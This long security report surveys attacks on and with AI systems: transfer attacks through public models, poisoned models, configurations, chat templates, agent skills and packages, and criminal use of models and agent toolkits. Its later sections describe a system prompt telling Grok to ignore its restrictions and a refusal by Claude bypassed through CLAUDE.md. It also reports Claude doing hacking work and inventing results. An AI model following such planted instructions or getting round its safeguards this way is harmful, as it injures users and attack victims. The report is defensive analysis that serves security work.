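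The skin-cancer model was 98% similar to its parent and the fruit model only 30%. Across the ten apps, similarity correlated closely with attack success (0.93), although the sample is small. *Smart App Attack* (2022) later demonstrated attacks on apps that recognised skin cancer, traffic signs and cash. Both studies are several years old, so their rates don't describe current apps.

### Weaknesses inherited from a public model

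Arakelyan and colleagues later tested, under more controlled conditions, whether a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weaknesses. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public models and attacked each one with proxies made from the same public model, which gave them about 20,000 pairs of target and proxy. The proxies differed from the targets in their training data, the number of layers added, and whether the developer had retrained the whole model or only the new layers at the end.

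How much of the model the developer had retrained mattered most. Attacks prepared on a proxy worked nearly as well as attacks prepared on the target itself when the developer had trained only the final layers, but much less well when the developer had retrained the whole model. Knowing the target's training data also helped the attacker, while the number of added layers made little difference.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the public model. It changed an image until the model's internal representation no longer resembled the original image's. This attack beat almost all the proxies, and they report that it stayed effective even when the developer had retrained the whole target model. In a separate test on one public model, having that model's weights was at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the target's weights.

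The paper also reports that its attack beat a strong attack based on queries to the target. That comparison is less impressive because it limited the rival attack to ten queries per image, while the paper says such attacks need thousands.

A more recent study, *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026), attacked classifiers built from public encoders for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors, usually on the scalp. An encoder converts EEG recordings into a more useful form, and developers can download one and train it for a task such as detecting seizures. The attack sent no queries to the classifiers. It used the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings for each possible answer, and altered each target recording in a single step.

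With three general-purpose encoders, the classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of 31.78 percentage points if the developer had trained only the last layer, and by 14.02 if the developer had retrained the whole model. The averages hide large differences, as some of the results for people whose recordings were not in the training data show:

| Public encoder and task | Part the developer trained | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after |
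|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-GPT, seizures | Last layer | 65.4% | 7.2% |
| Neuro-GPT, seizures | Whole model | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| CBraMod, imagined movements | Last layer | 45.4% | 13.5% |
| CBraMod, imagined movements | Whole model | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| MIRepNet, imagined movements | Last layer | 49.7% | 5.6% |
| MIRepNet, imagined movements | Whole model | 58.3% | 9.7% |

These are balanced accuracies, which give each possible answer equal weight. Random guessing would score 50% on the seizure task and 25% on the task with four imagined movements, so several of the classifiers were weak even before they were attacked.

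Retraining the whole model did little to protect MIRepNet, an encoder pre-trained specifically for imagined movements. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pre-training may preserve more of the structure that matters for the task, but they tested only one such encoder, so this is uncertain. If they are right, an invoice classifier fine-tuned from a public forgery detector could be easier to attack than one fine-tuned from a general image model.

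Knowing the task seems to have helped the attacker. Cong and colleagues tested another group's attack, which ignores the target's task. With the general-purpose encoders, it lowered accuracy by 5.93 points on average, compared with 22.90 for Cong and colleagues' own method, which used the labelled recordings. In the image experiments, however, an attack that used only the public model did well. The type of data may explain the difference, or one of these two attacks may be stronger.

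The labelled recordings didn't have to match the target's data closely. When the researchers took them from one person in a different dataset, accuracy on the movement task still fell by an average of 16.7 points. But the attacker must also know the correct answer for each recording and alter the digital signal before it reaches the classifier. Someone with that much access to a medical system could probably do harm in simpler ways.

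*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned from a public model inherit its weaknesses, so attacks that bypass the public model's safeguards can also work on them.

Retraining the whole model is the best-supported way for a developer to reduce transfer, although MIRepNet shows that this can fail. Starting from a model the attacker doesn't expect should also help, since attacks from random public models rarely worked on the Android apps. With language models, a different tokeniser (the part that splits text into tokens) might help, because text tuned to one model's tokens may split differently in another. The image and EEG experiments can't test this, since their models don't read text.

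### Proxies for commercial security products

An attacker can also build a proxy when the vendor has published no weights. The ATLAS catalogue includes several cases in which researchers did this. MITRE labels them "exercises" to distinguish them from incidents involving real attackers.

In 2021, Kaspersky attacked a neural network that detects malicious programs. MITRE lists the target as one of Kaspersky's antimalware models, but Kaspersky describes it as a simple network built to resemble the one in its product. Kaspersky trained the network on about 300 million files and set it to raise very few false alarms. At that setting, it detected about 60% of malicious files.

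With full access to the network, the researchers made about 89% of the malicious files undetectable to it by adding material that normally left the program working. They then assumed an attacker who couldn't see the network but had the antivirus software installed. Such an attacker can find out which file features the software measures and can scan files to learn its verdicts. The researchers trained proxies with different architectures from the target on new files labelled with these verdicts.

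Attacks prepared on the proxies took more steps but worked about as well as those prepared on the target, and sometimes better. Differences in training files and architecture gave the target no real protection here, probably in part because the proxies and the target measured the same features of each file and learned from similar verdicts.

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security studied Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote spam scores into email headers. They collected these scores, trained a copy of the scoring model on them, and used the copy to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. They published their work in a repository called Proof Pudding, so other people could start from their copy. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634.

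Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the CVE number, disputes how much the flaw matters in practice. Proofpoint rated it 3.7 out of 10 and said that the copied score was an intermediate value that didn't directly decide what to block, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that attackers couldn't copy this way. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but frequent updates do make a copied model go out of date. It also told customers how to stop the filter from adding scores to emails.

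Kaspersky similarly says that an attack that fools one model may still fail against its products, because they combine several models with other detection methods and send difficult cases to human analysts. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a malicious program would get past the complete product.

### Testing and repair by defenders

MITRE recommends limiting the release of model architectures and weights, because an attacker's proxy will be less accurate without them. It also suggests limiting queries and giving less precise outputs, which would have made Proofpoint's filter harder to copy. Limiting release suits a company that trains its own model, but one that fine-tunes a public model can hide only its own changes, not the weights it started from.

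Withholding weights also has limits. According to MITRE, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 out of concern about misuse, but researchers at Brown University reproduced it from published information and open-source artifacts before OpenAI released it. Reproducing a much larger modern model would cost far more, so withholding weights may now delay attackers for longer. But attackers may not need a full reproduction, since Kaspersky's proxy models only had to imitate the target's verdicts closely enough for attacks to transfer.

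The argument for publishing weights is that defenders get the same access as attackers. Defenders can look for weaknesses without a query limit, and anyone can repair a public model and share the result. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to let a defender harden a released encoder once and then use it for many tasks without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

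Kaspersky tried several published defences, with little success. Training a second model on the first one's scores didn't help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. A third method caught half of the altered files but also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones. Kaspersky also considered a network in which adding material to a file can only raise its suspicion score. This would block the attack it had tested, but an attacker might find a different kind of change that works.

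When a developer repairs a public model, the models that companies have already built from the old version keep the flaw. Each company has to notice the new release, fine-tune it and test it again. Meanwhile, attackers can still practice on the old weights, and on the repaired weights too if the developer publishes them.

Publication therefore helps defenders most when they test their own finished systems. The company with the invoice classifier can download the public model, prepare the same attacks and run them on its real classifier. It can measure the transfer rate before deploying the classifier, whereas an attacker has to guess it or risk sending invoices that the company will flag.

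## Altered models, configurations and packages published for others to load

A company that downloads a public model has to trust whoever published it. An attacker can exploit that trust without finding a vulnerable server, by copying a popular model, changing a part that few people inspect, publishing the copy under a plausible name and waiting for someone's program to load it.

Programs often load such files automatically. Many fetch a model by name when they start, and package managers install a framework's direct and indirect dependencies. The owner of the affected computer may therefore never have heard of the altered file.

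The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of artifact than for others:

| What the attacker alters or takes over | When the change takes effect | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | When a program loads it | Malicious files on a public site, no known victims |
| Configuration file | When a program fetches what it names | Two suspicious repositories |
| Abandoned account name | At the next download | Demonstrations on two cloud platforms |
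| Chat template | Whenever the model answers | Demonstrations and an unconfirmed survey |
| Agent skill | During installation or use | A criminal campaign, no named victims |
| Software package | During installation, start-up or use | Real attacks, one with a named victim |

### Model files that contain code

Many models in the PyTorch format are compressed pickle files. As with a forged LangGraph checkpoint, whoever writes the file can choose a function for the loader to call. The attacker can leave the weights unchanged, so the model works normally after the hidden code runs.

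In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malware on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, the malware opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of learning about them.

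Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, did not flag either model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* explains that the attacker had deliberately damaged the files. A pickle loader runs instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before the loader reached the damage. Picklescan stopped with an error at the damaged part and did not report the dangerous functions before it. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner.

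ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like tests of a new technique, partly because they didn't imitate a well-known model. The models show that the scanner could miss working malware, but not that anyone was harmed.

Malicious model files seem to be rare. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. That count excludes any malicious models the study's methods failed to detect.

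The safetensors format avoids this problem because it has no way to name a function. A safetensors file begins with a list of the names, shapes and positions of the model's arrays of numbers. The rest is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. The format doesn't protect against harmful behaviour trained into the weights. It also covers only the weights, and a repository may also contain scripts, a configuration file and a chat template.

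### Configurations that lead to other files

A configuration file can be dangerous without containing any code. Some of its settings are file paths, web addresses or names of other repositories, and a program may fetch files from those locations. Ding and colleagues describe an attack through Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. One of the library's official modules can load pickle files, so an attacker can publish a configuration that directs the module to a malicious pickle file. Someone who checked only the configuration or only the library might find nothing wrong.

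The Transformers library can also run Python files from a model's repository that are listed in its configuration, but only if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Some models don't work without it, so developers may get used to turning it on.

Ding and colleagues collected data from 150,000 Hugging Face repositories to find out how common hostile configurations are. Simple rules flagged 13,091 repositories for file paths, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories. The researchers then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with ConfigScan, a tool based on language models, checked the results by hand, and found only two that still looked dangerous.

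One rule probably caused many of the false alarms. It flagged configurations whose `_name_or_path` entry differed from the repository's name, but a fine-tuned model often has its parent's name in this entry, which is usually harmless. The abstract reports "thousands of suspicious repositories", which readers could easily mistake for thousands of attacks.

Both remaining repositories were called RagRetriever and referred to unknown repositories. One belonged to an account named HuggingWorm, so it may have been a security researcher's test. The study doesn't show how many hostile configurations ConfigScan would miss, because the researchers tried it only on repositories that the rules had already flagged.

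### Account names with a new owner

Programs usually identify a Hugging Face model by its owner's account name and the model's name. When an owner deletes an account, its name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that an attacker can register the old name and upload a different model under it. Programs that still use the old reference then load the attacker's model.

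If the owner deletes the account, those programs stop working, and the error may prompt a developer to investigate. The attack is harder to notice if the owner first moves the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and developers have no reason to update them. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and the programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

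Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 found reusable names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one name from each catalogue, uploaded a model with a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access. On Azure they got the permissions of the service running the model, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the malicious code afterwards and reported no victims.

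They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, sometimes in default settings. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That protects Vertex AI's customers, but not someone who downloads the same model directly.

A developer can prevent the substitution by requesting a specific commit, which identifies one exact version of a repository. An attacker who takes over the account can't put different files under the same commit identifier, so the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage.

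Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype called model namespace reuse "repo-jacking by another name" in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*. He noted that some software registries already hold vulnerable names with placeholder packages so that attackers can't claim them. A model site could do the same, but some names would then be permanently unavailable to honest newcomers.

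### Chat templates that add instructions

A chat template runs every time the model answers. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on one's own hardware, stores the template in the same file as the weights. An attacker can copy a GGUF model, edit only the template and republish the file. In an invoice system, for example, the altered template might look for the word "bank" and add an instruction to accept any change of account. An employee using the system would not see the added text, and the model could receive it as part of its system prompt.

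*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* points out that this attacker needs no access to the model's training or the computers that run it. The AI security company Pillar Security tested the attack on 18 open models and four programs for running them. According to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, altered templates could reduce the models' factual accuracy from 90% to 15% or make them give out web addresses chosen by the attacker.

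These results come from demonstrations. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that Pillar's first report on the technique did not demonstrate a widespread exploit. An unsigned web page, *Canary*, claims that a scan of 185,000 GGUF models found 24 malicious templates, with no false positives. If that is correct, such templates are already in circulation, but the figures are self-reported and don't show that anyone used the models.

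Standard malware scans are a poor defence against altered templates. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, says these templates pass Hugging Face's automated checks because they contain valid template code and no conventional malware. A person can detect the change more easily because templates are readable text, and an unexpected condition should stand out.

The number of templates to review may also be manageable. In January 2026 Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face, about 88% of them in the GGUF format, but only around 2,600 with distinct templates. Reviewers need to read the template in the file they downloaded, because Pillar Security found that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean one instead.

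Defenders can use templates too. Pillar wrote one that removed role markers from users' messages and marked where each message began and ended. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised the refusal rate for attempts to bypass safeguards by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

### Skills with a false prerequisite

Users of the personal agent OpenClaw can download skills from a marketplace, ClawHub. In early 2026 the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and classed 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills and Koi had classed 824 as malicious, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to about 8%.

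Attackers presented most ClawHavoc skills as ordinary tools, for tasks such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. The skills' instructions included a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't inspect. Mac users got a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

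These skills contained only text instructions that led to the malware, so a scan of the skill alone could miss it. Koi describes a user following the instructions, but Palo Alto Networks notes that an agent that can run commands may carry them out itself.

Koi also found six skills that used other methods. Two were functional search tools for a betting site, with one hidden line of code that gave an attacker control of the machine when someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

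The Hacker News (2026) reported that a separate group, OpenSourceMalware, had also flagged the campaign. ClawHavoc was therefore a real criminal operation with working malware, although Koi doesn't name any victims or say how many people installed the skills.

ClawHub, which had let anyone upload skills, added a way to report them and later two scanners, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. Palo Alto Networks studied the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available:

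- Two used almost the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install malware on Macs. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
- One had 22 MB of filler in a text file, which made it larger than many scanners will read. JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
- One told agents to recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change them after installation.
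- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before they could.

The last two skills are hard for a malware scanner to detect because the harmful part is an instruction in plain language, and a reviewer has to decide whether the advice is dishonest. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Palo Alto Networks reported them. Palo Alto Networks doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the scanners' miss rate can't be calculated from this result. It also sells Koi's security product, which gives it an interest in both sets of findings.

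### A package that copied every email

The publisher of postmark-mcp made the package look trustworthy before altering it. The package let agents send email through the Postmark email service. Postmark, which had never published its own MCP server on npm (the JavaScript package registry), says in a statement that it had nothing to do with the package. The first 15 versions worked properly. According to Koi, the only change in the next version, 1.0.16, was to send a blind copy of every email to an extra recipient.

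ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. The copied messages could include password resets and invoices. Installed copies continued to work, so each user had to remove the package.

The "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails" in Koi's article is an estimate. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* explains that Koi used weekly downloads to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed, and that the true number may be smaller. Downloads are a weak basis for this estimate because some users may never have sent an email with the package.

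### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than 100 model services through one interface. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its integrity. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the malicious version stole credentials from the build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, acknowledge two further mistakes by the company. All build steps shared one environment, and it contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Trivy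 could therefore obtain the PyPI password, even though it only needed to read code.

The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who reviewed it would not have found the malware. They hid the code in a file for LiteLLM's proxy server in the first malicious version. In the second, they added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run in programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

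LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That is hard to reconcile with a timeline by the security company Integrity360, in which researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, after a bug in it crashed their system. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 that day to check their systems, and this longer period is safer to use.

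Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. Someone who had never chosen LiteLLM could still be affected if a framework installed the newest version of LiteLLM for them.

Unlike the other attacks in this section, the LiteLLM supply chain attack has a named victim, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor describes itself as one of thousands of affected firms in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

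OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 "impacted" organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures come from an AI-generated summary, which does not specify how many of the organisations lost data. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the attackers compromised another package, telnyx, after the same exposure of credentials through Trivy.

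### False alarms and missed attacks

A scanner's usefulness depends on how common attacks are as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious item and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Applied to the collections described above, it would give these results:

| Collection | Malicious items found in the original survey | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
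| 705,000 public models | 91 | About 7,050 | 1.3% |
| 2,857 ClawHub skills | 341 | About 25 | 93% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, but a reviewer of the models would have to dismiss about 77 false alarms for every real attack. The developers could make the scanner less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

Real scanners are worse than this imaginary one in at least some respects. Picklescan missed the damaged files, and ClawHub's scanners missed a template that Koi had already publicly described. Ding and colleagues' simple rules were wrong about 998 of the 1,000 repositories in their sample. These results don't give a general miss rate, because nobody knows how many malicious files remain undetected in the public collections.

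### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the file is harmless.

A signature would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because its own publisher added the extra recipient and could have signed the new version. It might have exposed the LiteLLM packages, because the attackers had the PyPI password but would also have needed a signing key. Signatures only protect users who check them, and the publisher must keep the key away from the build system. If LiteLLM had stored a signing key with its other credentials, the attackers could have stolen it too.

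Users also have to know whose key to expect. An attacker who registers an abandoned Hugging Face account can sign a malicious model with a new key, and the signature will be valid. A program could detect the change of key only if it had stored the previous owner's key. The signature must also cover the template. Signing a whole GGUF file protects the template inside it, but if only the weights are signed, an attacker could still change a separate template.

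Since the attack, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images and told users how to get the original public key from a fixed commit. The attackers had not altered the images, however. For PyPI, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace the stored password with short-lived credentials, so that attackers who compromised a build tool would have much less to steal.

They also planned to wait before adopting new versions of the packages LiteLLM uses. A one-day delay would have kept both malicious LiteLLM versions off a user's machine. But attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys only 20 hours after the advisory, so a team that delays every update may also delay an urgent fix. It makes more sense to delay routine updates but install security fixes quickly, after checking that they come from the real publisher.

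## Published models and agent toolkits run by attackers

An attacker can also use a published artifact as its developers intended. Someone who wants to defraud the company in the invoice example could download an open-weight model and have it write emails that announce a supplier's new bank details. The victim doesn't have to load anything, and the model's publisher never sees the emails.

### Renting a model or running one

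A criminal who uses a hosted model depends on its provider, which can read the prompts and suspend the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends the contents of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model and uses the model's output to choose where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources associated with the malware. The malware's developers had prepared for this by letting operators replace the Gemini API keys remotely.

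Attackers who run a model on their own computers have no account to lose, and nobody else sees their prompts. With access to the weights, they can also modify the model and remove its safeguards. But large models need expensive hardware, and some criminals don't think running their own is worth the trouble. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reproduces forum posts in which one user recommends self-hosted models to avoid monitoring, while another considers commercial models effective and their restrictions easy to remove.

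Attackers sometimes run open-weight models through a hosting company instead of hosting the models themselves. EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, uses a small version of Meta's Llama to extract account numbers and payment deadlines from up to 5,000 stolen emails. A larger Llama model then drafts a fraudulent payment request in the victim's writing style. EvilTokens runs both models through Groq, which could detect and block this use. It uses an OpenAI model only for translation. Check Point Research thinks the EvilTokens developers kept the riskiest work away from OpenAI's closer monitoring, although price could also explain the choice.

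Attackers can also hide their identity when they use hosted AI services. Google saw one China-linked group try to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts, and another use software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, collected victims' keys for AI services, and requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner.

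Most documented cases involve hosted models, but this may partly reflect how investigators find cases. According to Check Point Research, either the attackers' own mistakes or a provider's monitoring exposed every operation in its digest. A careful criminal running a self-hosted model would avoid both.

### The models behind WormGPT

WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 for €60 to €100 a month. Its developers closed it in August, on the day a journalist identified one of them, but other sellers kept using the name. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, investigated two later versions, both Telegram chatbots, for the security company Cato Networks.

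| Version | Model | How the seller obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | GPT-J, from EleutherAI | Published model |
| "xzin0vich", October 2024 | Mixtral, from Mistral AI | Published weights or a hosting service |
| "keanu", February 2025 | Grok, from xAI | xAI's hosted service |

A seller called keanu ran a chatbot that passed customers' messages to Grok, with a system prompt instructing Grok to ignore its restrictions. The seller had no model of their own, so xAI could have ended the service by closing the account.

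The evidence that the xzin0vich chatbot runs on Mixtral is good but indirect. Simonovich got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which told it not to answer like the "standard Mixtral model". The chatbot also gave details that match Mixtral's architecture, such as the number of specialised subnetworks that process each token. These details are weaker evidence than the prompt, because they are public and a different model could have learned them in training. Mixtral's weights are public, so attackers could run it themselves, but several companies also host it, and Simonovich doesn't establish where this copy ran.

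Simonovich also thinks the seller probably fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, although the system prompt alone might explain the chatbot's behaviour. He told The Record, in *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025), that the sellers used system prompts to control the models and did not exploit a vulnerability in either. CyberScoop reports that products sold as WormGPT usually combine open-source models with other tools, but at least one of these two was a prompt attached to someone else's service.

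### Security-testing agents

Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals have long used the tools that these testers publish. Newer toolkits connect such tools to a language model, so an operator can state a goal and let the model choose the commands.

HexStrike AI is an MCP server that gives a model access to more than 150 security tools, including the network scanner Nmap. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that criminals were discussing HexStrike within 12 hours of Citrix announcing three flaws in its NetScaler network devices. One forum user claimed to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike, and others offered to sell lists of apparently vulnerable devices.

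These posts are evidence of interest and perhaps of scanning, but Check Point Research identified no organisation that an attacker had broken into with HexStrike. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws when Citrix announced it, so break-ins at the time don't show that the toolkit worked. Check Point's summary also repeats attackers' claims that HexStrike cut exploitation time from days to under 10 minutes, but the article later says only that an attacker can start the task in that time.

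Stronger evidence appeared in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had used HexStrike in an operation against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker also used Graphiti, a memory system, to record what the agent learned about the targets, and Strix, another agent toolkit, to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Google does not report whether the attacker gained access to either target.

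The only public evidence of Villager's use is its downloads. Cyberspike, a Chinese group, released this toolkit on PyPI in July 2025. Villager uses a DeepSeek model to break a goal into tasks, then runs them using a web browser and containers of Kali Linux, a collection of security tools. If a task fails, the model makes a new plan. The containers erase themselves and their logs after 24 hours, which is odd for a legitimate testing tool because testers usually need a record of their work.

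*Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) reports that the Villager toolkit was downloaded 10,030 times in about seven weeks, or roughly 200 times a day. During the investigation the rate was only about 70 a day, so many of the downloads probably came soon after release. Some may also have been automated. The researchers, who work for the security company Straiker, say the toolkit is in use "in the wild" because they found it on VirusTotal. However, they name no victim, and anyone can upload a file to that scanner, including a researcher. Their concern is still reasonable, since Cyberspike's earlier product contained AsyncRAT, a program that lets attackers control other people's computers.

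CyberStrikeAI connects a model to more than 100 security tools and provides ready-made roles and skills for different tests. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found it running at 21 IP addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Some of these may have belonged to honest testers, but one belonged to a criminal campaign that AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) had already described. In that campaign, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

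Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, also saw that address communicate with a FortiGate device. This ties CyberStrikeAI more closely to real break-ins than HexStrike or Villager. But AWS's account doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI, so nobody outside the group knows how much of the work the toolkit did. Team Cymru expects Chinese government hackers to adopt it because of its developer's contacts, but Russian speakers who apparently wanted money carried out the only attack Team Cymru identifies.

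The attackers got into FortiGate devices by finding management pages that were open to the internet and trying common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the software. They used at least two commercial models to plan attacks and write scripts. AWS knows from notes they left on an unprotected server that they mostly failed at anything harder. When a target had installed its patches and closed unnecessary ports, they moved on to another.

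Google has also seen attackers experiment with a published agent skill for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting site. The skill gives the model examples of mistakes to look for in new code.

### GTG-1002

Attackers can also assemble such a system themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group used MCP to connect Claude to common open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and told Claude it was helping a security company with authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that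 didn't work.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. Check Point Research notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems) and that independent researchers disputed the report. Anthropic's conclusions rested on its own records, so nobody else could check Claude's share of the work, the number of targets or the link to China. Other researchers could test whether the method was feasible, because Claude Code, MCP and the hacking tools are available to anyone. Anthropic's claim that Claude invented results is easier to believe than the rest, since the company had no obvious reason to make its product look unreliable.

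Chu cites the campaign as real-world confirmation that attackers exploit weaknesses in agents' tools and in the software around them. The campaign is poor evidence for that claim, because the attackers ran the agent themselves and used it against ordinary computer systems, not other people's agents.

A later case is better documented. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Researchers recovered files from the attacker's servers that recorded 1,088 prompts and the 5,317 commands the AI ran, about five per prompt.

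Claude refused to help at first. The attacker then pasted a long guide to penetration testing into `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Claude followed the guide in later sessions, so the attacker got past a commercial model's safeguards without access to its weights. Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks describe other intrusions that relied on commercial models, though some of these accounts may overlap.

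### Making weights harder to misuse

A publisher can't monitor weights that other people run, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the model itself. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't provide one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier safeguards of this kind rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material at all by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

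The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. An attacker who connects such a model to a search tool can therefore supply some of what the filter removed. The models were also small by current standards.

Filtering training data would probably be less effective against the crimes described here. Specialised knowledge about biological weapons appears in a fairly small set of texts, whereas hacking draws on general programming skill. EvilTokens needs a model that can summarise emails and imitate someone's writing style, and few people would want a model without those abilities.

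### Whether to publish

Publishers can't recall weights that criminals already have, whereas a provider can improve a hosted model's safeguards for everyone. How much those weights help criminals depends on what they could get without them. The Mexican attacker and the FortiGate group both used commercial models, which are still generally more capable than open-weight ones. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, the highest of any closed model, on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same index. This gap gives attackers a reason to prefer closed models, although a general index doesn't measure hacking skill.

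The gap offers little protection against fraud. The smaller Llama model in EvilTokens has only 8 billion parameters and is far less capable than either of these, but it can find a payment deadline in an email. Open-weight models could also become more useful to intruders if commercial providers get better at detecting malicious users.

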